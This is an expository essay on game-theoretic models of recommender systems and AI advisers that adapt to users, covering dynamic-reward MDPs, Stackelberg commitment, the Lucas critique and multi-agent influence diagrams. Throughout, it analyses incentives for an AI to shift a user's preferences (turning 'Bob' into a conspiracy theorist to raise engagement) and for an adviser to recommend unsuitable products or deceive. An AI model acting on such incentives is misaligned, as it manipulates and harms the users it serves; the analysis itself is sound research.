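# Games between humans and AI systems that adapt to each other

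## Preference influence and the human as a passive state

Preference influence is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without an AI system's behaviour. The most familiar setting is the recommender system, which picks posts, songs or products for each user using records of people's past behaviour. Chatbots and AI assistants raise the same issue. Much of the formal work treats the person as something the system acts on. But people also learn how a system behaves, guard against it and try to train it. Other models, many from game theory, describe these responses.

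Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report an experiment on the social network X in which users changed both their opinions and their use of the service. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7%, against 8.0% of those who stayed). Switching from the algorithmic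 feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the new follows. Users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm, so they still saw those accounts' posts in the chronological feed.

Party allegiance did not change in either group. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. On that division, a feed might well shift someone's policy priorities in seven weeks without changing their political identity. The experiment also gives no sign that users followed accounts to steer the feed. They may have followed them because they liked what they saw. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) holds that causation between preference and behaviour runs both ways, so people do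 what they like but also often come to like what they have already started doing.

### From a fixed reward to a changing one

The standard model of a system that makes one decision after another is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T and a reward function R. For a music service, the state might record the time of day and the last few songs, and an action is the next song to play. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the system takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, say in minutes of listening, and stays the same throughout. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over H steps,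 where H is the horizon.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that last assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward MDP is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where the new element Θ is a set of reward parameters. Each θ stands for a possible "cognitive state" of the person and has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be worth 100 to someone in one cognitive state and −100 in another. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the joint probability of the next external state and the next cognitive state, given the current pair and the AI's action.

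A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens, so a change in θ need not be preference influence in the strict sense. Carroll and colleagues think that a mere change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward, but they doubt that present techniques for learning rewards from human feedback can distinguish the two.

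Formally, θ can be treated as part of the state of an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score whole histories, every dynamic-reward MDP has an equivalent ordinary one, though its state may have to include the entire history. But adding θ to the state does not settle how to score those histories. If an action turns a person who hates it into a person who loves it, somebody must still choose whose evaluation counts.

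### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one external state and a man called Bob, who has two cognitive states, "natural" and "influenced". Bob starts out natural. At each step the AI either exposes him to conspiracy theories, which makes him influenced at the next step, or does nothing, which makes him natural at the next step. Natural Bob values the exposure at −100 and influenced Bob values it at 100. Natural Bob values doing nothing at 10 and influenced Bob values it at −100. These last two values follow from an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to this one.

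Now suppose we score each step by the value Bob gives it at the time. This is the "real-time reward" objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to it when they learn by trial and error to maximise engagement, because a click reflects the user's state at that moment. Over H steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving Bob alone earns 10H.

| Steps | Always expose | Never expose |
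|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives a higher real-time total than leaving him alone. Natural Bob would score three steps of exposure at −300 and three steps without it at 30, while influenced Bob would score them at 300 and −300. The real-time total for three steps of exposure is 100, which matches neither Bob's score because it uses natural Bob's preferences for the first step and influenced Bob's for the other two.

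Other ways of scoring also have defects. If the AI maximises reward as Bob judged it at the start, it does not influence a Bob who starts out natural. But it keeps an already influenced Bob as he is, and if he drifts back by chance, it will try to return him to the conspiracy theories. If only the final Bob's judgement counts, exposing him to conspiracy theories is optimal even with one step left, because the influenced Bob rates that exposure at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each, in some example, either leads to influence that looks undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal policy.

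A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This reply assumes that we can add up the satisfactions of Bob's successive selves on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. But the companion example gives it some force. In that example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She values the nudge at −100 while tired but, once energised, values further nudges at 100. Many people would side with the trainer here and against the recommender in Bob's case, although the two problems are mathematically identical. We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics which influence is welcome. Because the payoffs are invented, the examples show only that such incentives can arise, not how often real systems face them.

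### Influence measured against doing nothing

Identifying influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the path the person's evaluations would have taken if the AI had done nothing, and base three definitions on it. Let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing, and consider the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through.

- The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over such sequences under π_noop.
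- A policy *influences the reward* if it produces a different distribution.
- An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward.

If Bob is left alone for three steps, he stays in the natural state throughout. Under the policy that maximises real-time reward, he starts in the natural state and is in the influenced state for the second and third steps. The objective therefore creates an incentive for influence at a horizon of three steps, but not at two, where the best policy is to leave him alone.

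Carroll and colleagues prove that the result in Bob's example holds more generally, for finite problems with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a change that the person can never reverse. In these problems, if the changed person can yield a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged one, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at any sufficiently long horizon. Short horizons can also be unsafe. In another of their examples, a recommender that plans only one step ahead always serves clickbait because it doesn't account for the user's later disillusionment.

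The definition is broad in two respects. It applies whether or not the system gains anything from the change, so an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would count as an incentive for influence if that behaviour happened to shift people's tastes. It also covers good changes, so a tutoring program that leaves a pupil fond of algebra influences the reward just as Bob's recommender does. The definition also needs a clear meaning for "doing nothing", which is hard to define for a feed that has to show something.

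Bob is a passive human: he has evaluations but no actions, and his preferences are a state that changes by a fixed rule in response to the AI's actions. That rule, which moves him from one cognitive state to the other, is part of the environment. He reacts to the hundredth conspiracy theory exactly as he did to the first, and knowing what the recommender gains from his conversion would make no difference to him. If he had even the option of closing the app, the sums in the table might be different.

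### Players, best responses and commitment

A game in the technical sense has two or more players. Each chooses a policy, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A recommendation service and one of its users can be modeled this way. The service can push, filling the feed with whatever keeps people watching, or hold back. The user can rely on the feed, or stay guarded and open it rarely. Each cell of the payoff table lists the service's payoff first.

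| | User stays guarded | User relies on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Service pushes | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Service holds back | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

A best response is the policy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the service pushes, the user's best response is to stay guarded, which gives her 1 instead of 0. If it holds back, her best response is to rely on it, which gives her 2 instead of 1. The service's best response is to push whether she stays guarded or relies on it, because pushing gives it 2 instead of 1 in one case and 4 instead of 3 in the other.

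A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of which is a best response to the other. The only one here is for the service to push and the user to be guarded, with payoffs of 2 and 1. Both parties would prefer the bottom right cell, but it is not an equilibrium, because the service gains by starting to push when the user relies on it.

This changes if the service can publicly bind itself to a policy before the user chooses. If it commits to holding back, she relies on the feed and the service earns 3. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower best-responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its most profitable commitment and the follower best-responds to it.

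The service earns more by committing to hold back slightly more than half the time than by committing to hold back every time. If it holds back with probability q, the user expects 2q from relying on the feed and 1 from staying guarded, so she relies on it as long as q exceeds one half. The service then earns 4 − q, which is almost 3.5 when q is just above one half. The Stackelberg value of the game is 3.5, under the convention that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. The user gets barely more than 1, about what she had with no commitment.

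A critic might argue that if natural Bob truly minded, he would state a dislike large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. At −1,000 for the first step, exposure would not produce a net gain until the thirteenth step. But influenced Bob can raise his own figure in reply, natural Bob can then raise his, and, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the escalation never settles. Bob's two selves are playing a game that has no Nash equilibrium unless something caps the figures.

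### Anticipating, learning and trying to change the AI

Researchers have not settled on terms for people who are more than passive. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of research mostly on robots and human–machine teams, notes that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. It helps to separate three things a person may do.

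A person may *anticipate* the system's behaviour, as the guarded user in the game above does. She forecasts what the service will do and chooses her behaviour accordingly, without expecting to change the service.

A person may *learn*, using some rule to update their behaviour, beliefs or tastes from experience, without needing to forecast anything. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure of her own preferences and infers them from how much she enjoys what a provider chooses to offer. She learns most when the goods come one at a time. If they always come in the same combinations, she cannot tell which of them she enjoyed, and her mistakes about her tastes can persist or grow. Her estimate of her tastes changes, but a dynamic-reward MDP could easily record this as a change in the tastes themselves.

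Or a person may *try to change the AI* by treating each click as a lesson for the system. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a naive user, who responds to each item in the way she enjoys most now, with a strategic user, who maximises her enjoyment over all the items to come, given a belief about how the algorithm learns. A strategic listener may ignore a song she likes to avoid getting many more like it. In an experiment with 657 participants, those told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied on listening time.

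People also alter recommender systems without meaning to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign for a social good changed users' behaviour. The recommender learned from the new behaviour, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended.

Anticipating the AI and trying to change it both make a person strategic, and the same person can also learn. The models tend to include one of these capacities at a time. Cen and colleagues keep the listener's true tastes fixed and let her behaviour respond to the algorithm, whereas in the dynamic-reward MDP the tastes change and the person has no behaviour to adjust. Neither model alone can describe a user whose feed changes what she wants while she chooses what to let it learn about her.

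## When a responding human has to be modelled as a player

A user who stays guarded because she expects a feed to push content at her is doing something that Bob cannot do, but that alone does not mean she must be modelled as a second player. There is a good argument that a model with the AI as the only decision-maker can describe her just as well, provided she responds only to what the AI has done. The argument fails for responses to what the AI would do, and people often protect themselves by responding in that way.

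### The case for a single decision-maker

The argument has three steps.

1. A person who responds to an AI system by a fixed rule, however complicated, amounts to a transition function. Given what has happened so far and what the system does now, the rule fixes the probability of everything the person may do next.
2. Whatever the rule depends on, such as habits, moods, memories or suspicions, can go into the state.
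3. The AI therefore faces an ordinary MDP, and a single-agent model suffices.

A listener who closes a music app after three disappointing songs out of the last ten can be modelled by adding a record of those ten songs to the state. If she also predicts tomorrow's playlist from last month's, her forecast is a function of the record too, provided the record includes last month's playlist. The most general version is the ordinary MDP that Carroll and colleagues construct, which keeps the whole history in its state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is that history's score. This construction can represent any human habit, however intricate, though the state may grow too large to compute with.

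In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue against using control theory, the engineering counterpart of the MDP, to plan economic policy, but they accept that it would be the right tool if people formed their expectations mechanically from past prices. So a person can learn and make forecasts without having to be modelled as a player, and an AI that exploits a learner whose rule it knows is solving a control problem.

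### Responses to a policy

Suppose two video services have identical records of showing a user only harmless clips for a month. One has bound itself never to push conspiracy theories, while the other is free to start tomorrow and would profit from doing so. A user who knows this relies on the first service and stays guarded with the second. Her behaviour differs even though the history s and today's clip a are the same, so no single rule T(s′ | s, a) can describe it. The rule must also depend on the service's policy π, which we write as T_π(s′ | s, a).

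A defender of the reduction can answer that nobody perceives a policy directly. People learn about it from announcements, audits or news reports, and these events can go into the state like any others. This works if the system is bound to what it announces. Its designer then chooses among whole policies, knowing how users will respond to each. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) describes a related set-up in which the environment's rules in each round depend on the policy just deployed and on the previous round's rules. If we treat each deployment as one action and the current rules as the state, we have a single-agent problem again.

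We can't treat the user as part of the system's environment from the start if the system isn't committed to a policy. The user's expectations then depend on which actions would benefit the system, and those depend on what she expects. We can't write down a transition rule until we have solved for both policies together, and a pair of policies that solves both is an equilibrium. Once we have found an equilibrium, each player faces an ordinary MDP with the other's policy built into the environment, but we have to model the interaction as a game to find that equilibrium.

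A finite MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but the service's best commitment in the feed game was random. Randomising helps there only because the user responds to the probability itself.

### The Lucas critique

Macroeconomists ran into this problem in the 1970s. Governments were using statistical models of the economy to compare policies, and Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons were invalid. With b standing for the parameters that describe people's behaviour, the models had the form

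y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, b, ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables and ε a random shock. Economists estimated b from past data and then tried out different values of x. But b summarises decisions that people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. If the policy rule has parameters λ, Lucas proposed, b should be a function b(λ). An openly temporary income-tax surcharge, for instance, immediately raises the share of their disposable income that people spend, because they know that their income will recover. A model fitted to earlier years would miss this.

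Lucas argued that the old models' good short-term forecasts were no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. The same applies to a recommender trained on logs of user behaviour. If the service has never pushed conspiracy theories, the logs may show loyal users who rarely leave, and a simulation based on them will predict that users stay whatever the service shows. But users who hear about a change of policy may leave. If the change is secret, the old model may stay accurate for a while. Lucas expected people to discover an unannounced change only gradually, and in a way that outsiders could not predict.

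Kydland and Prescott applied this to a planner who cannot make binding promises. Suppose a society would rather have no houses on a flood plain but would want to protect any that were built. People who know this build there, and the government then builds dams. Each government decision is the best one in the circumstances, taking the whole future into account, but the result is worse than if the government could have bound itself never to build the dams. Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if it is best at every point given the situation at that point, and they show that such a policy is generally not optimal.

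Machine learning researchers have drawn a similar distinction. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the transition rule and the reward function depend on the deployed policy. They call a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it creates, and *performatively optimal* if it earns the most once its effect on the environment is counted. In the feed game, pushing is the only stable policy, although the service could earn more by committing to hold back some of the time. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work had sought only stable policies, by repeatedly retraining on the environment that the last policy produced.

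Retraining may never settle. Mandal and colleagues prove that it does for a modified objective, under assumptions about how the environment responds. But *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that other agents' responses are often discontinuous. In the feed game, for example, a tiny change in how often the service holds back can switch the user from guarded to reliant. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action in environments that respond to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to a forecast of what the chooser will do. These agents can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose actions are the best ones given that the agent follows it. In some cases they cannot settle at all. In the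 feed game, they cannot settle on holding back, because it is never a best response.

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports experiments in which people were asked to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or touching the screen. The bar's height depended on the person's action h and on a hidden machine action m. In one experiment, with 20 participants, the machine set m = Lh and adjusted the slope L to reduce its own cost. People's actions shifted towards the machine's optimum, even though they went on choosing well for themselves given the slope. They adapted to the policy, but they could discover it only by moving and watching the bar, so a sufficiently detailed learning rule might also describe their behaviour. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who act on what they expect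 a machine's policy to be before they have experienced it.

### A stochastic game with changeable rewards

A model of preference influence on a responding human must allow the person's reward to change and the person to act. A stochastic game is an MDP with more than one decision-maker. Adding changeable rewards gives the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, C, T, R_θ, V⟩, where C contains the person's choices, such as staying, leaving or ignoring a recommendation, and V is the AI's own reward. The transition rule is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a, c), so the next state and the person's next tastes depend on both the AI's action and the person's choice. The AI follows a policy π and the person a policy σ. If σ is fixed, or if C contains only one choice, the model reduces to a dynamic-reward MDP.

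We still have to say what the person is trying to maximise, and there are two natural candidates. A *present-minded* person evaluates the whole future by her current reward function. But a later self with other tastes will make the later choices, so she has to forecast that self as well as the AI. Kydland and Prescott describe a solution of this kind by the economist Robert Pollak for generations with conflicting preferences. Each generation does what is best by its own preferences, given what later ones will do. A *far-sighted* person instead maximises the real-time total, which adds up the satisfactions of all her successive selves, each by its own standard.

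### Bob with a way out

Suppose Bob can permanently close his account before any of five steps. Using the service is worth 10 a step to him in either cognitive state. Seeing conspiracy theories adds −100 if he is in his natural state and 100 if he is in his influenced state. Not seeing them adds 0 in his natural state and −100 in his influenced state. His cognitive state changes by the same rule as before. These numbers are illustrative and differ slightly from those in Carroll and colleagues' example.

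| | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob stays and the AI exposes him | −90 | 110 |
| Bob stays and the AI does nothing | 10 | −90 |
| Bob has left | 0 | 0 |

The AI's reward is whatever Bob feels at the time, and 0 once he has left. If he stays throughout, constant exposure gives the AI a total of −90 + 4 × 110 = 350, and doing nothing gives it 50. An AI using a single-agent model that assumes Bob will stay would therefore choose exposure. By Bob's original preferences, however, constant exposure is worth 5 × (−90) = −450, and doing nothing is worth 50.

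Now suppose Bob is present-minded and can foresee the AI's behaviour. He cannot plan to try the service and leave if it turns out badly, because after one exposure he will want to stay. He leaves at the start if he expects exposure and stays if he expects the AI to do nothing. If the AI must commit to either constant exposure or none, it therefore commits to none and earns 50 instead of 0.

If the AI cannot bind itself to a promise, it loses Bob. It may promise to leave him alone, but with three or more steps left, it profits most by exposing a natural Bob at once. Doing so earns 350 with five steps left. With three left, it earns −90 + 2 × 110 = 130, against 30 for doing nothing. Bob can work this out, so he doesn't believe the promise and closes his account. Both of them get 0, though both would have preferred the 50. This is the same problem as in the flood plain example, except that here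 people stay away.

If Bob gives probability p to constant exposure and 1 − p to being left alone, staying is worth −450p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 500p, so he leaves once p exceeds one in ten. A harmless service that cannot prove it is harmless will therefore lose Bob even if he is only mildly suspicious. The same calculation limits how much Bob gains from the AI's ability to commit. An AI that can bind itself does better by publicly committing to convert a random tenth of its users and leave the rest alone than by never exposing anyone. Bob is then just willing to stay, and the AI expects 0.1 × 350 + 0.9 × 50 = 80. Bob's foresight guarantees that he does no worse on average, by his own standards, than if he had left, but he may still lose his preferences.

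The result also depends on whether the Bob who anticipates the AI is present-minded or far-sighted. A far-sighted Bob would score constant exposure at 350, as the AI does, and would knowingly choose it. Anticipation protects a person's present preferences, whether or not they are worth protecting. For example, a present-minded Diana who foresees her AI trainer's nudges will delete the app, even if the nudges would do her good.

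### Learning from experience

A Bob who only learns is much worse off. Suppose he starts out trusting the service and revises his expectations as he sees what it does. The AI exposes him at the first step. He now knows that this service shows people conspiracy theories, which he would have objected to before, but the exposure has also influenced him, and the prospect of more is now worth 110 a step to him. So he stays, the AI gets its 350, and his original self's score is −450. A single-agent model describes this Bob perfectly, because he reacts only to what has already happened.

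Learning from experience could protect Bob in some cases. Everything above assumes that he remembers what the service did but judges it by his present tastes. If he also remembers how it felt, the −90 from the first step might drive him away even after his tastes have changed. An AI that knew this would leave him alone, since its total reward for exposing him would be −90. Learning would also protect him if conversion took several exposures, because he would feel the first one with his natural tastes and could act on it before they changed. Other people's experience could warn him in time, but users who had already been converted would recommend the service warmly.

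### Where the reduction works

We don't need the game to predict what happens when Bob learns, but it still provides benchmarks. The AI gets 350 from a Bob who learns, and at most 80 from a present-minded Bob who foresees its policy, even if it can commit to any policy. The difference of 270 is the AI's gain from the learning Bob's lack of foresight. A single-agent model produces the 350 but not the benchmark of 80.

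A game also records the second party's payoffs separately. An ordinary MDP has one reward function, which counts Bob's conversion as a success. But a dynamic-reward MDP already records Bob's own evaluations, so the −450 can be read off without a game. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that allows a policy only if every cognitive state's reward function rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The option to leave is a much weaker safeguard, because it gives a veto only to the self who is deciding at the time and compares the service with having no service at all. If closing his account would lower Bob's reward by 500, perhaps because all his friends use the service, he would stay even though he fully foresaw his conversion.

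## Influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker

An AI adviser often knows something that its user doesn't, and the user has to decide how far to trust it. A model of the two must record both who knows what and who chooses what. The multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch set out in 2003, does this in a graph with three kinds of node. A chance node is a fact that no player chooses, a decision node is one player's choice, and a utility node is one player's payoff. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that its value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the player sees the value of the node where the arrow starts before choosing.

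A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) consists of a set of players, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are chance, decision or utility nodes, and a probability distribution for each chance and utility node given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The decision nodes have no distributions until the players choose policies. The diagram then becomes an ordinary probability model, from which we can calculate each player's expected payoff.

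### An adviser and a user

Suppose an AI shopping adviser can tell whether a product suits a user, which it does one time in three. The adviser recommends the product or stays silent, and she then buys it or doesn't. The diagram has five nodes:

- *Suitability* is a chance node.
- *Advice* is the adviser's decision, with an information link from Suitability.
- *Purchase* is the user's decision, with an information link from Advice only.
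- *The adviser's payoff* is 6 if she buys, minus 3 if it recommended an unsuitable product. It depends on all three nodes above.
- *The user's payoff* is 6 if she buys a suitable product, −6 if she buys an unsuitable one and 0 if she buys nothing. It depends on Suitability and Purchase.

If she always followed recommendations, the adviser would recommend everything, because even an unsuitable sale would earn it 6 − 3 = 3. Its recommendations would then carry no information, and her expected payoff from following one would be (1/3) × 6 − (2/3) × 6 = −2, so she would stop following them.

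In equilibrium, both randomise. The adviser recommends every suitable product and half of the unsuitable ones. A recommended product then suits the user half the time, so she is indifferent between buying and not buying. She buys half of what the adviser recommends, which makes recommending an unsuitable product worth ½ × 6 − 3 = 0, so the adviser is indifferent too. The adviser's expected payoff is 1 and the user's is 0, which is no more than she would get without an adviser. If the adviser could commit to recommending only suitable products, each would expect 2.

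There is one other equilibrium, in which the adviser never recommends anything and she would ignore it if it did. Both then get 0.

Koller and Milch call one decision *strategically relevant* to another if changing the policy at the first can make an optimal policy at the second no longer optimal. Here, each decision is relevant to the other. The adviser needs to know how readily the customer buys. The customer sees the adviser's recommendation, but she needs to know its policy to work out what the recommendation implies about the product.

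Their test for relevance uses only the graph. We add a parent to the Advice node to represent the adviser's policy, and ask whether this parent could still carry information about the user's payoff once we know what she has seen and chosen. It could, because a recommendation from an honest adviser is stronger evidence of suitability than one from an adviser that recommends everything. If we add an information link from Suitability to Purchase, the parent no longer carries any further information about her payoff, and she can ignore the adviser's policy.

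### Subgames and empty threats

Relevance also shows which parts of a game we can solve separately. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines a subgame of a MAID as a part that contains everything relevant to the decisions in it, along with any nodes on a path between its members. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

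This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose a user can see whether her adviser has inserted sponsored suggestions before she chooses to stay or leave. If she stays, the adviser gets 3 and she gets 1 with sponsored suggestions, while the adviser gets 2 and she gets 3 without them. If she leaves, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, she threatens to leave if she sees sponsored suggestions, so the adviser inserts none. But if the adviser did insert them, she would get 1 by staying and 0 by leaving. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the adviser therefore inserts them and she stays, so her option to leave does not protect her.

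A second refinement, the *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium, requires policies to remain best responses when the players make certain small mistakes. Neither refinement removes the silent equilibrium of the shopping game. Subgame perfection doesn't remove it because each decision is relevant to the other, so the game has no smaller subgame. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't remove it because the adviser may recommend products by mistake equally often whether or not they suit the shopper. A recommended product then still suits her only one time in three, so ignoring the recommendation remains her best response.

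We could also draw these games as trees, with a branch for each possible event. The conversion preserves the Nash equilibria, but the tree can be exponentially larger and can make subgames harder to identify. For example, if the user wanted a gift and cared only whether the adviser had recommended it, we could solve her decision separately in the diagram but not in the tree, because she doesn't know whether she is on the "suitable" or the "unsuitable" branch.

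### Policies as nodes in the graph

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) turns MAIDs into causal models. In a *causal game*, the arrows between ordinary nodes represent causes, so analysts can use the diagram to predict the effects of an intervention. A *structural causal game* also moves all the randomness into separate noise variables, so analysts can use it to answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

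The diagram can also include a node for each player's policy, with arrows from whatever the player takes into account in choosing it. An arrow from the adviser's policy to the user's policy means that she chooses how to treat recommendations based on how the adviser makes them. The arrow from Advice to Purchase only means that she sees each recommendation. The diagram for a strategic user has both arrows, while the diagram for a user who buys half of all recommended products out of habit has only the arrow from Advice to Purchase. If the adviser also chooses its policy based on the user's, the arrows between the policies form a loop.

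The policy nodes let us distinguish two kinds of intervention. A *post-policy* intervention occurs after the players have chosen their policies, so nobody adapts. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the players know about the change and can respond. Suppose a regulator takes control of the shopping adviser, starting from the equilibrium in which both sides randomise. The user's expected payoffs are as follows.

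| The adviser now recommends | User doesn't know | User knows and adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Every product | −1 | 0 |
| Only suitable products | 1 | 2 |

A user who doesn't know whether the adviser is honest keeps buying half of what it recommends. If she knows, she buys everything it recommends when it is honest and nothing when it isn't. Making the adviser honest without telling her therefore gives her only half the possible benefit.

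These causal questions may have several answers, one for each equilibrium. If the players had started in the silent equilibrium, a user who didn't know about the change would ignore all recommendations and get 0 in both cases. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a worker knows whether he is hard-working or lazy, and an automated hiring system sees only whether he has a degree. Sending him to university without informing the system of the intervention gives him an expected payoff of either −1.5 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium.

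They also apply the method to the British home insurance market, where firms' pricing algorithms charged existing customers more than new ones. The regulator proposed to ban this and expected customers to benefit on average. In a simplified model fitted to market data, two firms charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244 before the ban, and charge everyone £250 or £288 after it. The average customer's gain from buying insurance falls from £52 to about £23, but rises to £72 if the regulator also eliminates the cost of switching. These figures depend on strong assumptions, including only two firms and a particular equilibrium, but they show how a rule that looks helpful at current prices can harm customers once firms adapt.

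Counterfactual questions need more assumptions. One such question is whether a user who bought an unsuitable product on the adviser's recommendation would have bought it had the adviser stayed silent. In the equilibrium where both randomise, she wouldn't have, because she never buys without a recommendation. But equilibrium fixes only the probabilities of her choices, not how her choice in one situation relates to what she would have done in another, and infinitely many mechanisms would produce the same probabilities. Hammond and colleagues assume that each situation has its own independent source of randomness.

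### Influence, signalling, intention and deception

Causal diagrams can show whether an adviser gains by influencing someone or just happens to influence them. Hammond and colleagues describe the *instrumental control incentive*, a concept from single-agent diagrams. An agent has this incentive when it can benefit from manipulating a variable, which requires a path from its decision through that variable to its payoff. The shopping adviser has such a path through Purchase. If it earned no commission, its recommendations could still affect what the shopper buys, but it would have no incentive to influence her. The instrumental control incentive is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence, which also covers changes that don't benefit the system.

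*Signalling* is influence through what an action reveals about something the other player can't see. We can test for it by having the adviser recommend products at random and telling the user that it is doing so. If the recommendations stop affecting her, they had influenced her only through signalling. That is the case here, because she buys nothing when she knows the recommendations are random.

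*Intention* can be tested with a counterfactual. The adviser recommends an unsuitable product in order to sell it if a guaranteed sale would remove its reason to recommend the product. Here it would, because the adviser could then stay silent and avoid the penalty of 3. The adviser doesn't intend her loss in this sense, because it would have the same reasons to recommend the product if someone promised to refund her.

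On a common-sense definition, the adviser *deceives* the user if it intentionally causes her to believe something false that the adviser doesn't believe. Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) have no nodes for beliefs, but we can infer beliefs from behaviour. We can say the user believes the product suits her if she acts as she would if she saw that it did, and would have acted differently if she had seen that it didn't.

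It follows that nobody can deceive her about a variable she observes. If she sees that the product is unsuitable, she acts as someone who has seen this, so she can't also meet the condition for believing the opposite. But an information link means that she notices the fact and takes it in, which we can't assume of a warning in small print. The adviser could also deceive her about something she has to infer, such as whether the ingredients on the label are good for her. When her probability is between 0 and 1, the definition doesn't clearly settle whether she has been deceived. For example, in the equilibrium where both randomise, recommending an unsuitable product raises her probability that it suits her from a third to a half. Her new probability is further from the truth in this case but correct on average. Whether equilibrium leaves any room for manipulation is a separate question.

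### Players with different pictures of the game

Everything so far assumes that both players know the correct diagram, know that the other knows it, and so on. Without this assumption, "the other player's best response" would be ambiguous, since each player might be solving a different game. But users are often wrong about what an adviser gains from their choices.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption that all players agree about the game. Its model consists of a set of players and a set of *subjective multi-agent influence diagrams* (subjective MAIDs), one of which is true. Each subjective MAID combines an ordinary MAID with every player's probabilities over the whole set. The players can therefore disagree about the game and about one another's beliefs, though each must know their own beliefs.

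Suppose our user is certain that the adviser earns its 6 only when she buys something suitable, and that everyone knows this. In fact the adviser earns 6 on any sale, and it knows she is mistaken. The two players could not have reached these beliefs by starting with the same probabilities and seeing different evidence. Her certainty would require those starting probabilities to give the true situation no chance, and then no evidence could have led the adviser to believe it.

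Foxabbott and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium fits such cases badly because it requires each player to respond well to the other's policy, but not to find that policy sensible. It therefore allows the equilibrium in which both randomise. In that equilibrium, the user would have to expect unsuitable recommendations half the time, even though she believes the adviser could only lose by making them.

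Their alternative limits how deeply the players think about each other. It starts with the innermost belief, solves it as a problem for one decision-maker, inserts the answer one level up and repeats. Our user assumes the adviser is honest, so she buys whatever it recommends. The adviser foresees this and recommends everything, expecting a payoff of 6 − (2/3) × 3 = 4. She expects 2 but averages −2. Her mistake about the adviser's commission lowered her average payoff by 2 and quadrupled the adviser's.

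The outcome depends heavily on how many steps of reasoning the players take. A user who thinks one step further expects the adviser to recommend everything, so she buys nothing and gets 0, while the adviser loses 2 in penalties. If the adviser then thinks one step beyond her, it stops recommending unsuitable products, but she still doesn't believe its recommendations. To use this method on real people, we would need evidence about how many steps they take.

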